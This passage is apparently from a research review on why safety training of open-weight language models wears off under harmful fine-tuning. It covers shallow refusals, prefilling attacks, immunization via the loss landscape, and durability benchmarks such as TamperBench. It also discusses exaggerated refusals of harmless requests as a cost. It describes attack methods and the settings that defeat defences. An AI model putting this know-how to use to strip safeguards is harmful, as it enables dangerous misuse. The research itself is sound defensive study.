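To test this on real text, Li, Chen and colleagues pretrained language models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus enough text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts, to make up between zero and 25% of the total. They then trained simple classifiers to recognize toxic text from the activity of individual attention heads, the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher for the model with the most 4chan text than for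 the model with none, but more of its heads gave very accurate classifiers. Those heads matter most because the correction method used in the study adjusts only the 30 heads with the most accurate classifiers.

The method, inference-time intervention, shifts the activity of those heads away from the toxic direction as the model generates text. Without it, the models became steadily more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose, but with it, toxicity first fell and then rose again, so a moderate amount of 4chan text gave the least toxic output. The researchers say they included 25%, which is more than they would recommend, to make sure they had passed the best amount.

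O'Brien and colleagues accept this argument for tendencies but not for technical knowledge. A developer could follow both findings by removing papers on dangerous virology while keeping some abusive forum posts. But keeping the posts, unlike removing the papers, creates a risk if the model is open-weight. Inference-time intervention runs alongside the model as it writes, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out and use the more toxic model without it.

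## How long does the protection last, and why does it wear off?

Most protection against harmful fine-tuning wears off within a few hundred gradient steps. Papers that introduce a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers have confirmed several hundred at best, according to Hossain and colleagues, citing Casper and colleagues. Protection from text-based methods wears off too. CTRL, for example, failed against larger numbers of harmful samples even in its developers' own tests.

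Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why the protection wears off. They concern the first words of an answer, the large amount of pretraining text, and the shape of the loss around the released model. More than one could be true.

### Refusals depend on the first few words

When Llama-2-7B-Chat receives a dangerous request, it nearly always opens with "I cannot" or "I apologize". It did so for 96.1% of the 330 requests that Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, put to it. They argue that safety training mostly teaches a model to open its answers this way and hardly changes what it would write afterwards. They call this shallow safety alignment. (Xiangyu Qi also led the 2023 study of 10-sample attacks.)

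One test of this idea used pretrained models without any safety training and supplied the first words of their answers. Without a supplied opening, the pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When its answers had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", this fell to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A pretrained model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can succeed just by making the opening likely.

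Qi and colleagues also compared the token-by-token predictions of safety-trained models and their pretrained versions on harmful answers. The predictions differed a lot for the first few tokens and much less after that. Safety training therefore does little to stop a model from continuing an answer that has started badly. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied 42.1% of the time. Ordinary safety data can't teach a model to recover from such a start, because people who write safe answers don't begin with harmful text and then switch to a safe answer.

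Fine-tuning works so quickly partly because it most strongly changes the opening of the answer, on which safety depends. A model that refuses finds the opening of a harmful answer the most unlikely part, so the first few tokens have the highest loss. They also have the largest gradients (the slope of the loss), which produce the biggest updates. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 100 harmful samples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

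Benign fine-tuning may damage a model's safety in a similar way. Chat models learn to open harmless answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the samples in a task dataset usually start with the answer. That mismatch also produces large gradients on the first tokens. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on SAMSum, the set of chat summaries, the attack success rate reached 22.1% in the first ten steps and had risen only to 25.5% after more than 600.

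Raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps prevented most of this damage. After training on SAMSum, the compliance rate was 3.8% instead of 23.4%. The gradual start did not help with harmful samples, where the rate was 89.4% instead of 88.9%. Benign fine-tuning therefore seems to reduce safety partly because training starts too abruptly, whereas harmful samples increase compliance even when it starts gradually.

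The clearest evidence that the first tokens matter comes from protecting them. Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning loss to strongly limit how far the model's predictions for the first five tokens could move from the original ones, and only weakly limit later tokens. After training on the 100 harmful samples, the attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 86.2% when the weak limit applied to every token. A fine-tuning service could adopt this loss, but someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to use it.

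### Teaching a model to recover from a bad start

A developer can also address shallowness through the training text. Qi and colleagues wrote what they call safety recovery examples, in which a dangerous request comes first, then the opening of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. The harmful part ran to as many as 100 tokens, though half the time they left it out. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples, mixed with ordinary instructions, and then attacked it. These were the attack success rates:

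| Attack or later training | Original model | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| First five tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Chat summaries (SAMSum) | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| 100 harmful samples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| 100 obedience samples | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Harmful samples with a trigger, tested with the trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% |

The recovery examples nearly eliminated the first three problems but only reduced the last three. This suggests that shallowness isn't the only reason safety wears off, because otherwise a model with deeper refusals should have resisted harmful samples much better. Still, a drop from 88.9% to 55.2% is a lot for 256 examples. Qi and colleagues had to add them to a finished model because Meta hasn't published Llama 2's safety data, and they expect including such examples from the start to work better.

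Later work has made refusals deeper by other means. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that introduces safety data in stages. It suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly overall as standard training on preferred and rejected answers. Between the 20th and the 100th token, the average suppression across three models rose from 3.3 to 9.0. According to the paper, this is why the models better resisted attacks that supply the start of an answer.

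Perhaps only the model's refusal is shallow, not its recognition of harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted models' answers by inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model's internal state at those tokens distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and more clearly the longer the answer had run. Its state at the answer's ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal. A provider could use this to stop harmful answers midway, but an attacker running the model on their own computer would not insert the tokens.

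### Do models drift back towards their pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that safety training is fragile because it uses far fewer tokens than pretraining, which uses trillions. In their account, later fine-tuning therefore pulls the model back towards its pretrained behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity.

Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store that text with the model's help, so training on several datasets is like compressing them all with one limited tool. Ji and colleagues ask what happens to the compression of a large dataset and a small one when someone adds a little of a third. Under their assumptions, the damage to each is inversely proportional to its size:

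size of dataset × change in the model's distance from that dataset ≈ the same for both

Researchers have compared pretraining and safety training to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair puts equal force on both, but the weaker spring, which represents the smaller set of safety text, stretches further. If a model were trained on 10,000 times as much pretraining text as safety text, a small disturbance would move it about 10,000 times as far from the safety text as from the pretraining text.

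The theorem leaves out an important factor, the order of training. It describes a model that fits all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. In the D2D tests, the same rewritten text worked far better after the harmful samples than before them. Ji and colleagues name a different assumption, about how probability is spread over the possible texts, as the main theoretical limitation.

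In one experiment, researchers saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on answers written by another. In all 27 comparisons, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327, and the lower loss may only mean that the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text.

The other experiment is more relevant to choosing safety data. Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the largest number of safe answers were the safest at first, but their safety fell faster, and they ended up less safe than the others. In every case, safety fell steeply at first and then more slowly. The same thing happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative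 ones.

This faster fall may not hold generally. It would mean that adding safety examples makes a model more fragile, and the experiments of Hsiung and colleagues suggest otherwise. Their Llama-2-7B models that had trained on more safety examples stayed safer after customization on everyday instructions, and very slightly safer after 100 harmful samples. The two groups used different data and measures, which may explain the conflict.

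Other results also suggest that the pull of pretraining is weaker than the theorem implies. A general pull should act during any further training, but a gentle start removed most of the harm from chat summaries, and Tice and colleagues' models kept their good behaviour through further training on unrelated tasks. Harmful samples would also teach a model to comply whether or not its pretraining pulled in the same direction. The drift-back account is most convincing as an explanation of why a few samples undo so much, since the model can already comply and the samples only have to bring that behaviour back.

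That reading fits the resistance of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had no dangerous knowledge to return to. Ji and colleagues also recommend cleaning the pretraining data, though they consider it expensive. They compared three model sizes up to 7 billion parameters and found a steeper initial fall in the larger ones, as well as in models with more pretraining. The fall could be steeper still in today's much larger systems, but they are far outside the range tested.

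### Stronger refusals buy steps

A toy calculation shows why making a model refuse more firmly doesn't protect it for long. The numbers are only an illustration. Let a single number z stand for the strength of a model's refusal, so that the chance of refusing a dangerous request is given by the logistic function:

chance of refusing = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training on a harmful sample lowers −log(chance of complying). The slope of that loss with respect to z happens to be the chance of refusing. At a learning rate of 0.5, each harmful step therefore changes z as follows:

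new z = z − 0.5 × chance of refusing

We can count refusal as lost once z falls below 0, where the model complies more often than it refuses. One model starts at z = 2 and another at z = 6.

| Harmful steps | Chance of refusing, from z = 2 | Chance of refusing, from z = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| 6 | 46.5% | 95.4% |
| 10 | 28.5% | 77.4% |
| 14 | 19.6% | 47.8% |

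The first model loses its refusal after 6 steps and the second after 14. Before the attack, the first model complied with about one dangerous request in eight and the second with about one in 400, so a nearly fiftyfold reduction in ordinary failures delayed the loss of refusal by eight steps. Even a model that started at z = 20, where it would comply with about one request in 485 million, would last only 42 steps.

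The extra strength makes the protection last only slightly longer because the slope stays close to 1 for as long as the model refuses confidently. The less likely the model is to give a harmful answer, the more strongly the loss pushes it towards that answer. For the same reason, a near-perfect score on a safety test before release is a poor guide to how long the safety will last.

A flat region would help in a different way, by making each fine-tuning step smaller. If the slope were a tenth as steep everywhere, the first model would last about 57 steps instead of 6. In this toy example, though, an attacker could cancel the benefit by raising the learning rate tenfold. In a real model with billions of parameters, the loss may be much steeper in some directions than in others, which would limit how far an attacker could raise the learning rate.

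### The shape of the loss

The condition number measures this unevenness. At any point, the loss curves sharply in some directions and gently in others, and the condition number is the sharpest curvature divided by the gentlest:

κ = σ_max / σ_min

The condition number is 1 for a loss shaped like a round bowl and high for one shaped like a long, narrow valley. For example, the two-parameter loss ½(100x² + y²) has a condition number of 100. Any learning rate above 0.02 makes x overshoot further with every step. At a safe rate of 0.01, each step removes only 1% of the remaining distance in y, so halving that distance takes 69 steps. With a condition number of 10,000 and the learning rate lowered to match, it would take about 6,900.

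Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, propose to immunize a model by making this number high for a harmful task and low for other tasks. They start from a standard result for bowl-shaped losses:

(distance to the best parameters after t steps)² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t × (distance at the start)²

Under their definition, a model is immunized if its internal features give the harmful task a much higher condition number than the raw data would, don't raise the condition number for the original task, and still perform well on that original task. They also show that no set of features can make the harmful data hard to learn and the ordinary data easy if both vary along the same directions, in the same order of importance. That could be a serious obstacle for language models, since harmful answers use much the same language as harmless ones. Their theory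 covers only linear models, in which the attacker trains a new final layer, and their experiments with deep networks use images.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) pointed out a flaw in this reasoning. The formula only puts an upper limit on the remaining distance. A high condition number makes that limit fall slowly, but the attacker can still close the distance much faster.

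If the attacker starts at x = 1 and y = 1, the two-parameter loss is 50.5. One step at a learning rate of 0.01 takes x to 0 and y to 0.99, and the loss falls to 0.49. That step removes 99% of the loss, despite a condition number of 100, because the loss is steep at the starting point.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore derive a lower limit on what remains. Leaving out the constants, it has this form:

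remaining loss ≥ (starting loss, shrinking slowly if κ is high) − (a term that grows with the learning rate and the squared gradients along the way)

To slow an attack reliably, a defender needs a high condition number and small gradients on harmful data, so the released model should sit on a plateau of the harmful loss. The BECON method trains on safety examples and adds two penalties. The first penalizes any fall in the harmful loss after a trial step in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. The second sharpens the steepest direction and flattens the gentlest, using estimates from small groups of harmful samples.

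They tested each part on Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on 1,000 samples, of which 20% were harmful and the rest were maths problems. The harmful score was 23.9% with ordinary safety training, 20.1% with only the condition-number penalty added, 10.4% with only the plateau penalty added, and 3.7% with both. The reduction clearly came more from flatness than from the condition number.

The protection lasted only for a while against an attacker who trains on harmful samples alone. These are the harmful scores for BECON and two older defences, TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise is designed to turn a model's internal representation of harmful text into noise.

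| Epochs of harmful training | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

All three ended at about the same level. Multiplying the attacker's learning rate by five had a similar effect and raised BECON's score from 1.0% to 34.3%. Nguyen and colleagues say their method slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it, as the lower limit implies. The theory also assumes plain gradient descent on the whole dataset, but their simulated attacker used AdamW. This common optimizer divides each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, so small gradients probably slow it less than the formula suggests.

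*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports fundamental limits on defences that work by slowing training down, and suggests cryptography or changes to the model's architecture instead. Curating text gives a developer even less control over the shape of the loss, because choosing text by perplexity or wording doesn't select for flatness. Pharmacist comes closest to doing so, since it scores safety examples after a simulated harmful step, but it selects for safe answers after that step rather than for a flat loss.

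### Defences that failed under a different random seed

Some reports of durable protection have depended on small details of the test. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined RepNoise and TAR, which had both looked strong in earlier tests, using the models their developers had released. The RepNoise model had still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful samples. TAR's developers reported that it resisted as many as 5,000 steps across 28 attacks, and in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) they called it the first method to prove robust under their tests.

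Qi and colleagues first repeated the RepNoise developers' own test with the same model, code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the harmful samples. The original code kept the samples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Shuffling let them run the attack five times with different random seeds, and trying different seeds was enough for some attacks to succeed. The same was true of TAR. An attacker needs only one successful run, so an average over several runs, or a single run in which the attack happens to fail, can make a defence look much safer than it is.

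Other changes that weakened the defences were just as minor:

- using different software to run the same attack
- slightly altering the training settings
- changing the format of the prompts in the safety test

Qi and colleagues also found that methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge often leave it in the model, where an attacker can easily recover it. A model could score low on WMDP, the multiple-choice test that *Deep Ignorance* later used in a modified form, and still have the knowledge.

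They recommend that developers claim only what they have tested. They compare this to the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that nobody can open it. A defence could carry a similar label, stating the number of fine-tuning steps, the kinds of attack and the range of settings it withstood.

### TamperBench

TamperBench, a test suite by Hossain and colleagues, is the broadest attempt so far to test defences under the same conditions. Its nine attacks include two kinds of benign fine-tuning and six harmful kinds, one of them in French. The ninth alters the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights. The researchers searched for the most harmful settings for every attack except the ninth, which takes too much computing.

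The most effective attack combined harmful samples with a prompt that makes the model's instructions conflict. It scored 0.84 on average on the scale from 0 to 1, and was the most damaging attack for 14 of the 21 models. But the choice of attack made little difference, because the other kinds of harmful fine-tuning averaged between 0.76 and 0.82.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a built-in defence: TAR, circuit breaking, CRL, LAT or ReFAT. Only TAR noticeably reduced the worst-case score, from 0.88 to 0.76. After malicious attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model, but it had lost much of its general ability before any attack. CRL lowered the average score after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but made no difference against malicious attacks.

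Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves, to two versions of Llama-3-8B and to Qwen3-8B:

- CTRL, which rewrites everyday answers
- Booster, which reduces what an attacker gains from a simulated harmful step
- TAR, which rehearses longer attacks during safety training
- T-Vaccine, which disturbs selected layers during safety training so that refusals survive such disturbances
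- CRL, which groups harmful requests together in the model's internal states, so that it can't answer them in detail
- RSN-Tune, which trains only neurons that respond to harmful requests and that other tasks don't need
- SDD, which teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that harmful fine-tuning also damages its other abilities

None of the defences withstood every attack. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, models defended with Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune or SDD had average scores under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

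CTRL is the only one of the seven defences tested by Hossain and colleagues that works by curating text, and their study, which did not include D2D, is the closest thing to an independent replication of it. They trained for five epochs instead of the original 50, because 50 made the model forget too much. In a first check with a single attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CTRL reduced the score from 0.58 to 0.37. But when the attacker could search for the best configuration, the average score under malicious attacks was at least 0.70 on both Llama models. Even these scores may overstate CTRL's protection, because the protected models had become very poor at general questions and may have given lower-quality harmful answers too.

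Other defences also held up better against weak attackers than strong ones. Hossain and colleagues tried a milder attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, and tuned two defences specifically against it. Booster reduced the score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but reduced that of the pretrained Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. A simplified version of TAR reduced the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full-strength attack, all of these defended models scored at least 0.82. Such defences could be useful when a few harmful samples slip into a customer's data, but they offer almost no protection against someone who sets out to remove them.

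### Measuring the delay

If a defence only delays an attack, a score taken at the end misses most of its effect. Two models may both be thoroughly compromised after 1,000 steps, though one failed at step 20 and the other at step 800. *TamperTest*, another framework for testing open-weight models, therefore measures safety and general ability throughout the fine-tuning run and combines the results into a single figure, the tamper resistance integral. Repeating the CTRL and D2D tests this way would show by how many steps the rewritten text delays an attack, which neither paper reports.

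The value of a delay also depends on the cost of each step. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost of the 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* at about $200, while Maiwald and colleagues estimate $50. Each step costs more on a larger model, but when the post was written, its author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps changes with size. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, the total cost rose with size. Ji and colleagues found that larger language models revert faster, which suggests that the number of steps needed to remove refusals could fall as models grow, offsetting some of the higher cost per step.

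## What does the protection cost in task performance?

A defence that only delays an attack can still be worth having if it costs honest users very little. The cost can take four forms:

- The model becomes less accurate on the customer's task.
- Its answers to ordinary questions become less helpful.
- It refuses harmless requests that look dangerous.
- The developer spends extra computing time on preparing the text or training on it.

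A defence can do well on one measure of performance and badly on another, so it matters which ones researchers used. CTRL and D2D report helpfulness but not accuracy on specific tasks. Pharmacist reports accuracy and time but not helpfulness. None of the three papers tests whether its models refused harmless requests.

### Helpfulness with D2D and CTRL

To check that D2D left models useful, Liu and colleagues gave them 15,000 everyday requests after customization. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on the four qualities that D2D also uses to filter its rewrites. The average scores for Llama-3-8B were:

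| Defence | Explicitly harmful samples | Obedience samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.74 | 3.89 |
| Plain safety examples mixed in | 3.62 | 3.74 |
| Self-distillation | 3.57 | 3.44 |
| D2D beforehand | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| D2D mixed in | 3.80 | 3.93 |
| D2D at all three stages | 3.91 | 4.02 |
| The same, without the helpfulness check | 1.18 | 1.39 |

The collapse in the last row comes from training on garbled text, so the helpfulness check is essential. With the check, D2D didn't make answers noticeably less helpful. Using D2D beforehand raised the score for all four models under both attacks, though only by 0.02 to 0.14 points. The only drop at any stage was on Mistral-7B, from 3.51 to 3.44, when the text was mixed into the explicitly harmful data.

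Liu and colleagues write that plain safety examples "notably" reduce usefulness because they differ from the customer's data and distract the model from it. The evidence is fairly weak. Across the four models and two attacks, safety examples lowered the score by an average of 0.08 points, and the score rose slightly in two of the eight cases.

Deleting data reduced helpfulness more clearly. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and colleagues removed the most surprising half of the contaminated dataset. This made Llama-3-8B slightly safer than using D2D beforehand did, but its helpfulness fell to 3.39. Removing a random half gave 3.42, so the loss probably came from training on less data.

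The gains with CTRL were larger. Liu and colleagues measured helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 5, and CTRL raised it by 0.12 to 0.35 points for all four models under both attacks. After the attack with 50 harmful samples, Llama-3-8B scored 3.88 with CTRL and 3.53 without it, while ChatGLM-6B scored 3.16 with CTRL and 3.04 without it.

The exceptions occurred when Liu and colleagues mixed the rewritten text with harmful samples instead of using it first. Llama-3-8B became less helpful when the dataset had 10,000 everyday samples plus obedience samples. Their explanation is that obedience samples make a model's answers fuller by teaching it to follow instructions to the letter, and CTRL counteracts this. They expect the effect to be stronger in small models such as ChatGLM-6B. In another test, they mixed in rewritten safety examples, and Llama-3-8B's score barely changed, from 3.71 to 3.69.

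In all these comparisons, the undefended models had also trained on harmful samples, which may have made their ordinary answers worse. A defence could then seem to improve helpfulness just by limiting that damage. An honest customer would want to know whether a protected model does as well as an unprotected one after both train on clean data. Liu and colleagues don't report this comparison for either method.

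### Do the gains come from a stronger writer?

GPT-4o is a much stronger model than Llama-3-8B, so training on its answers could make the smaller model more helpful whether or not the answers relate to safety. Two results in the D2D paper support this. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the answers without the safety phrases, Llama-3-8B scored 3.84, more than halfway from its score with no defence to its score with the full method. When Llama-3-8B rewrote the data in its own words (self-distillation), it scored lower than with no defence.

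CTRL's results fit less well, since the protected model apparently does its own rewriting and still becomes more helpful. CTRL discards unhelpful rewrites, which might account for some of the gain. The undefended models may also not have had the extra round of training on everyday questions, in which case that training alone could explain the gain.

A stronger writer therefore probably explains much of D2D's gain, but it can't explain CTRL's. Researchers could test this for D2D by training a model on ordinary GPT-4o answers to the same questions, with no safety phrases and no selection by perplexity. If the model became as helpful as with D2D, the gain would come from copying a better model. A developer whose own model is already as good as the rewriter may not get the same gain.

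### What the scores can miss

In D2D, GPT-4o writes the training text, decides which rewrites are helpful enough to keep, and then grades the trained model on the same four qualities. A model that has learned to sound like GPT-4o may score higher for that alone. The scoring instructions also favour long answers. An answer must be "exhaustive in its coverage" to get full marks for comprehensiveness, and D2D prompts GPT-4o to add ideas when it rewrites text. Customers who want a one-line answer might not find the longer answers better.

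Liu and colleagues also report a BERT score, which measures how closely an answer matches a reference answer. It uses the internal representations of BERT, a small language model, to match words with similar meanings. With explicitly harmful samples, Llama-3-8B scored 0.85 without a defence and 0.86 with D2D beforehand. But the BERT score doesn't test correctness either, because an answer that says the capital of Australia is Sydney will closely match a reference that says it is Canberra.

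Both measures detect a broken model. For example, the BERT score fell to 0.26 when the helpfulness check was missing. The measures are much less suited to detecting a small loss of accuracy in areas such as programming or medicine. The everyday requests came from the same sources as the training text (Alpaca, BeaverTails and Dolly), so a model could do well on them even if it had become worse at other things.

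When Hossain and colleagues independently tested CTRL, the protected models became very poor at general questions. Their set-up differed from the original, so this doesn't refute the helpfulness gains, but it does suggest that high ratings from a judging model can't replace a test with right and wrong answers.

### Accuracy on the customer's task

Liu, Mu and colleagues did use such a test for Pharmacist. In their main experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B on safety examples, customized it mostly on school maths problems, and then tested it on 1,000 new ones. Averaged over five shares of harmful data in the customization set, from none to 30%, its accuracy was 13.8% with the 5,000 safety examples that Pharmacist selected and 12.44% with 5,000 random ones.

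The paper gives an average of 11.0% for the full set of 11,604 examples, and a gain of 2.8 percentage points from selection. But the five results in that row (11.5%, 11.8%, 12.7%, 11.7% and 10.4%) average 11.62%, so the gain is 2.18 points. Each result has a margin of error of about two points, and a model that solves only one problem in eight isn't a very sensitive test of how much a defence reduces performance.

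The other models and tasks give a mixed picture. These are the accuracies when 10% of the customer's data was harmful:

| Model and task | All safety examples | Random selection | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, news topics | 83.8% | 83.9% | 88.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, film reviews | 93.6% | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, maths | 49.7% | 53.8% | 53.0% |
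| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 60.7% | 64.4% | 60.1% |

Liu, Mu and colleagues write that Pharmacist had the highest average accuracy across the three models, but their figures contradict this. Random selection averaged 43.60% on maths and Pharmacist averaged 42.23%. On Qwen2.5-7B, Pharmacist was the least accurate of the three methods. Its best result was on news topics, where it beat random selection by 4.5 points.

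The amount of safety training may affect task accuracy more than the choice of examples. Models trained on a random selection were at least as accurate as those trained on the full dataset in nearly every row, and about four points more accurate for the two stronger models. Liu, Mu and colleagues also combined each set of examples with four defences that change the training procedure. On Llama-2-7B, 5,000 random examples gave better maths accuracy than all 11,604 with each of these defences. At 20 epochs, the full set takes about 23,000 training steps, and the smaller sets take 10,000. The longer training on refusals may simply have made the model somewhat worse at other tasks.

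Greater safety doesn't always reduce accuracy, however. When Liu, Mu and colleagues switched to RepNoise-Refusal, the dataset that made Llama-2-7B so much safer, average maths accuracy with all the examples was 14.72%. That is higher than the average for any of the BeaverTails selections. Here selection lowered accuracy slightly, to 14.0% with Pharmacist and 13.84% with a random half. These differences are much smaller than the loss of nearly 20 points on safe questions when Li and colleagues removed all text about unsafe effects from MedSafetyWorld.

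None of these figures gives the full cost of safety training, because Liu, Mu and colleagues didn't customize a model that had skipped it.

### Computing time

Choosing the examples with Pharmacist took 3.87 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor. Safety training on Llama-2-7B then took 1.29 hours instead of 3.01. For a single model, the total including customization was 5.46 hours, compared with 3.31 without selection. Liu, Mu and colleagues point out that the selection only has to be done once, since others can download the chosen examples.

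Each training run on the smaller dataset saves 1.72 hours, which makes up for the time spent selecting examples by the third run. With slower defences, the first run can be enough. Training with RepNoise took 9.96 hours on the full dataset and 4.30 on the selected examples, a saving of 5.66 hours. But choosing examples at random saves practically the same amount of training time and takes no extra time itself, so only its modest gain in safety can justify the hours Pharmacist adds.

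Reusing the selection also assumes that examples chosen with one model suit another. Liu, Mu and colleagues compared Llama, Gemma and Qwen but used the same model for selection and training each time, so their results don't show whether this is true.

For D2D, Liu and colleagues list 22 hours of GPU time among their fine-tuning settings but give no separate figure for the rewriting, which probably costs more. For 500 samples, D2D needs GPT-4o to produce and rate about 104,000 rewrites. CTRL needs about 162,500 rewrites for the same number of samples.

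Both methods rank rewrites by their perplexity under a particular model, so a developer protecting a different model would have to repeat the search or accept text chosen for the old one. If the ranking contributes as little as the D2D experiments suggest, accepting the old text would be fine. So would asking for only one good rewrite of each answer, which would reduce the number of rewrites from 104,000 to 500.

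### Refusing harmless requests

A model can learn to refuse too much. Models that see mostly dangerous requests paired with refusals may come to associate refusing with certain words, and then refuse "How can I kill weeds?" because of the word "kill". Bianchi and colleagues call this exaggerated safety. They tested it with 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, a collection written for this purpose. The prompts were of five kinds, ten of each:

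- words with two meanings ("Where can I shoot a photo?")
- figures of speech, such as killing time
- violent verbs with harmless targets, such as weeds
- real discrimination against nonsensical groups ("why are black olives weaker than men?")
- nonsensical discrimination against real groups

After fine-tuning on 20,000 ordinary instructions with 2,000 safety examples mixed in, LLaMA-7B refused more than half of the harmless test prompts. Bianchi and colleagues also compared answers by hand and often preferred those from the model trained without safety examples.

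Standard tests barely detected the problem. With the 2,000 safety examples, accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell only from 77.16% to 77.09%. When ChatGPT compared the model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the model's win rate rose from 30.17% to 33.00%, though this was within the margin of error.

These results come from a 2023 model with no prior safety training, so a modern chat model may react less. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) compares other kinds of defence on XSTest and on FalseReject, a set of harmless instructions disguised as malicious ones. On Qwen3, the defences differed only marginally, apparently because the model's original safety training mostly determined what it refused. The 250 harmless prompts in the full XSTest may also no longer challenge the best models, according to *Chasing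 Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), which uses them.

The most relevant recent measurement for training text is in *Refuse without Refusal*, where a fixed polite opening on every safe answer was enough to increase wrongful refusals. It didn't involve later harmful fine-tuning. Running XSTest on models protected with CTRL, D2D or Pharmacist would take very little effort, and the results might well differ between methods. Pharmacist's safety training seems to consist entirely of dangerous requests, which is the situation most likely to produce exaggerated refusals. D2D's rewritten answers address the question, so they are less likely to teach a model to refuse. They may instead teach it to add unrequested advice about ethics and responsibility. XSTest wouldn't count that as a refusal, and GPT-4o might score it higher for being comprehensive.

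### Does a protected model still learn new tasks as fast?

Trainability, the optional condition that Rosati and colleagues set for immunization, concerns how quickly a model learns harmless tasks. A single accuracy figure at the end of training can hide a large difference, as these invented figures show:

| Steps of harmless training | Original model | Immunized model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 15% |
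| 500 | 58% | 35% |
| 2,000 | 60% | 59% |

A test after 2,000 steps would find a cost of one point. A customer who could only afford 500 steps would lose 23.

None of the three text-based methods has been properly tested for this. With CTRL, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the protected models only on harmful samples. With D2D, they measured helpfulness after 20 epochs of customization, but only on everyday questions that the models could already answer. Liu, Mu and colleagues came closest because they used tasks that were new to their models, maths and news classification, but they report accuracy only at the end, after 2,000 steps.

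Researchers studying other kinds of immunization give trainability more attention, at least in principle. Zheng and colleagues' definition requires that other tasks not become harder to learn. But their formal setting includes only one other task, the one the model was pretrained on, so the definition guarantees nothing about new tasks. Nguyen and colleagues report that BECON largely preserves trainability. This is worth checking on a wide range of tasks, because the method flattens the loss on harmful text, and neither of its two penalties requires the loss on harmless text to stay steep. Some studies don't address the question at all. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), a small comparison of three defences applied during safety training, used ten harmful prompts and did not measure performance on the customer's task.

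Rewritten or selected text probably does little harm to trainability, because the developer trains on it in the ordinary way and does nothing deliberate to make the weights harder to change. This is also a reason to expect little resistance to harmful fine-tuning, since an attacker's fine-tuning changes the weights by the same process as an honest customer's.
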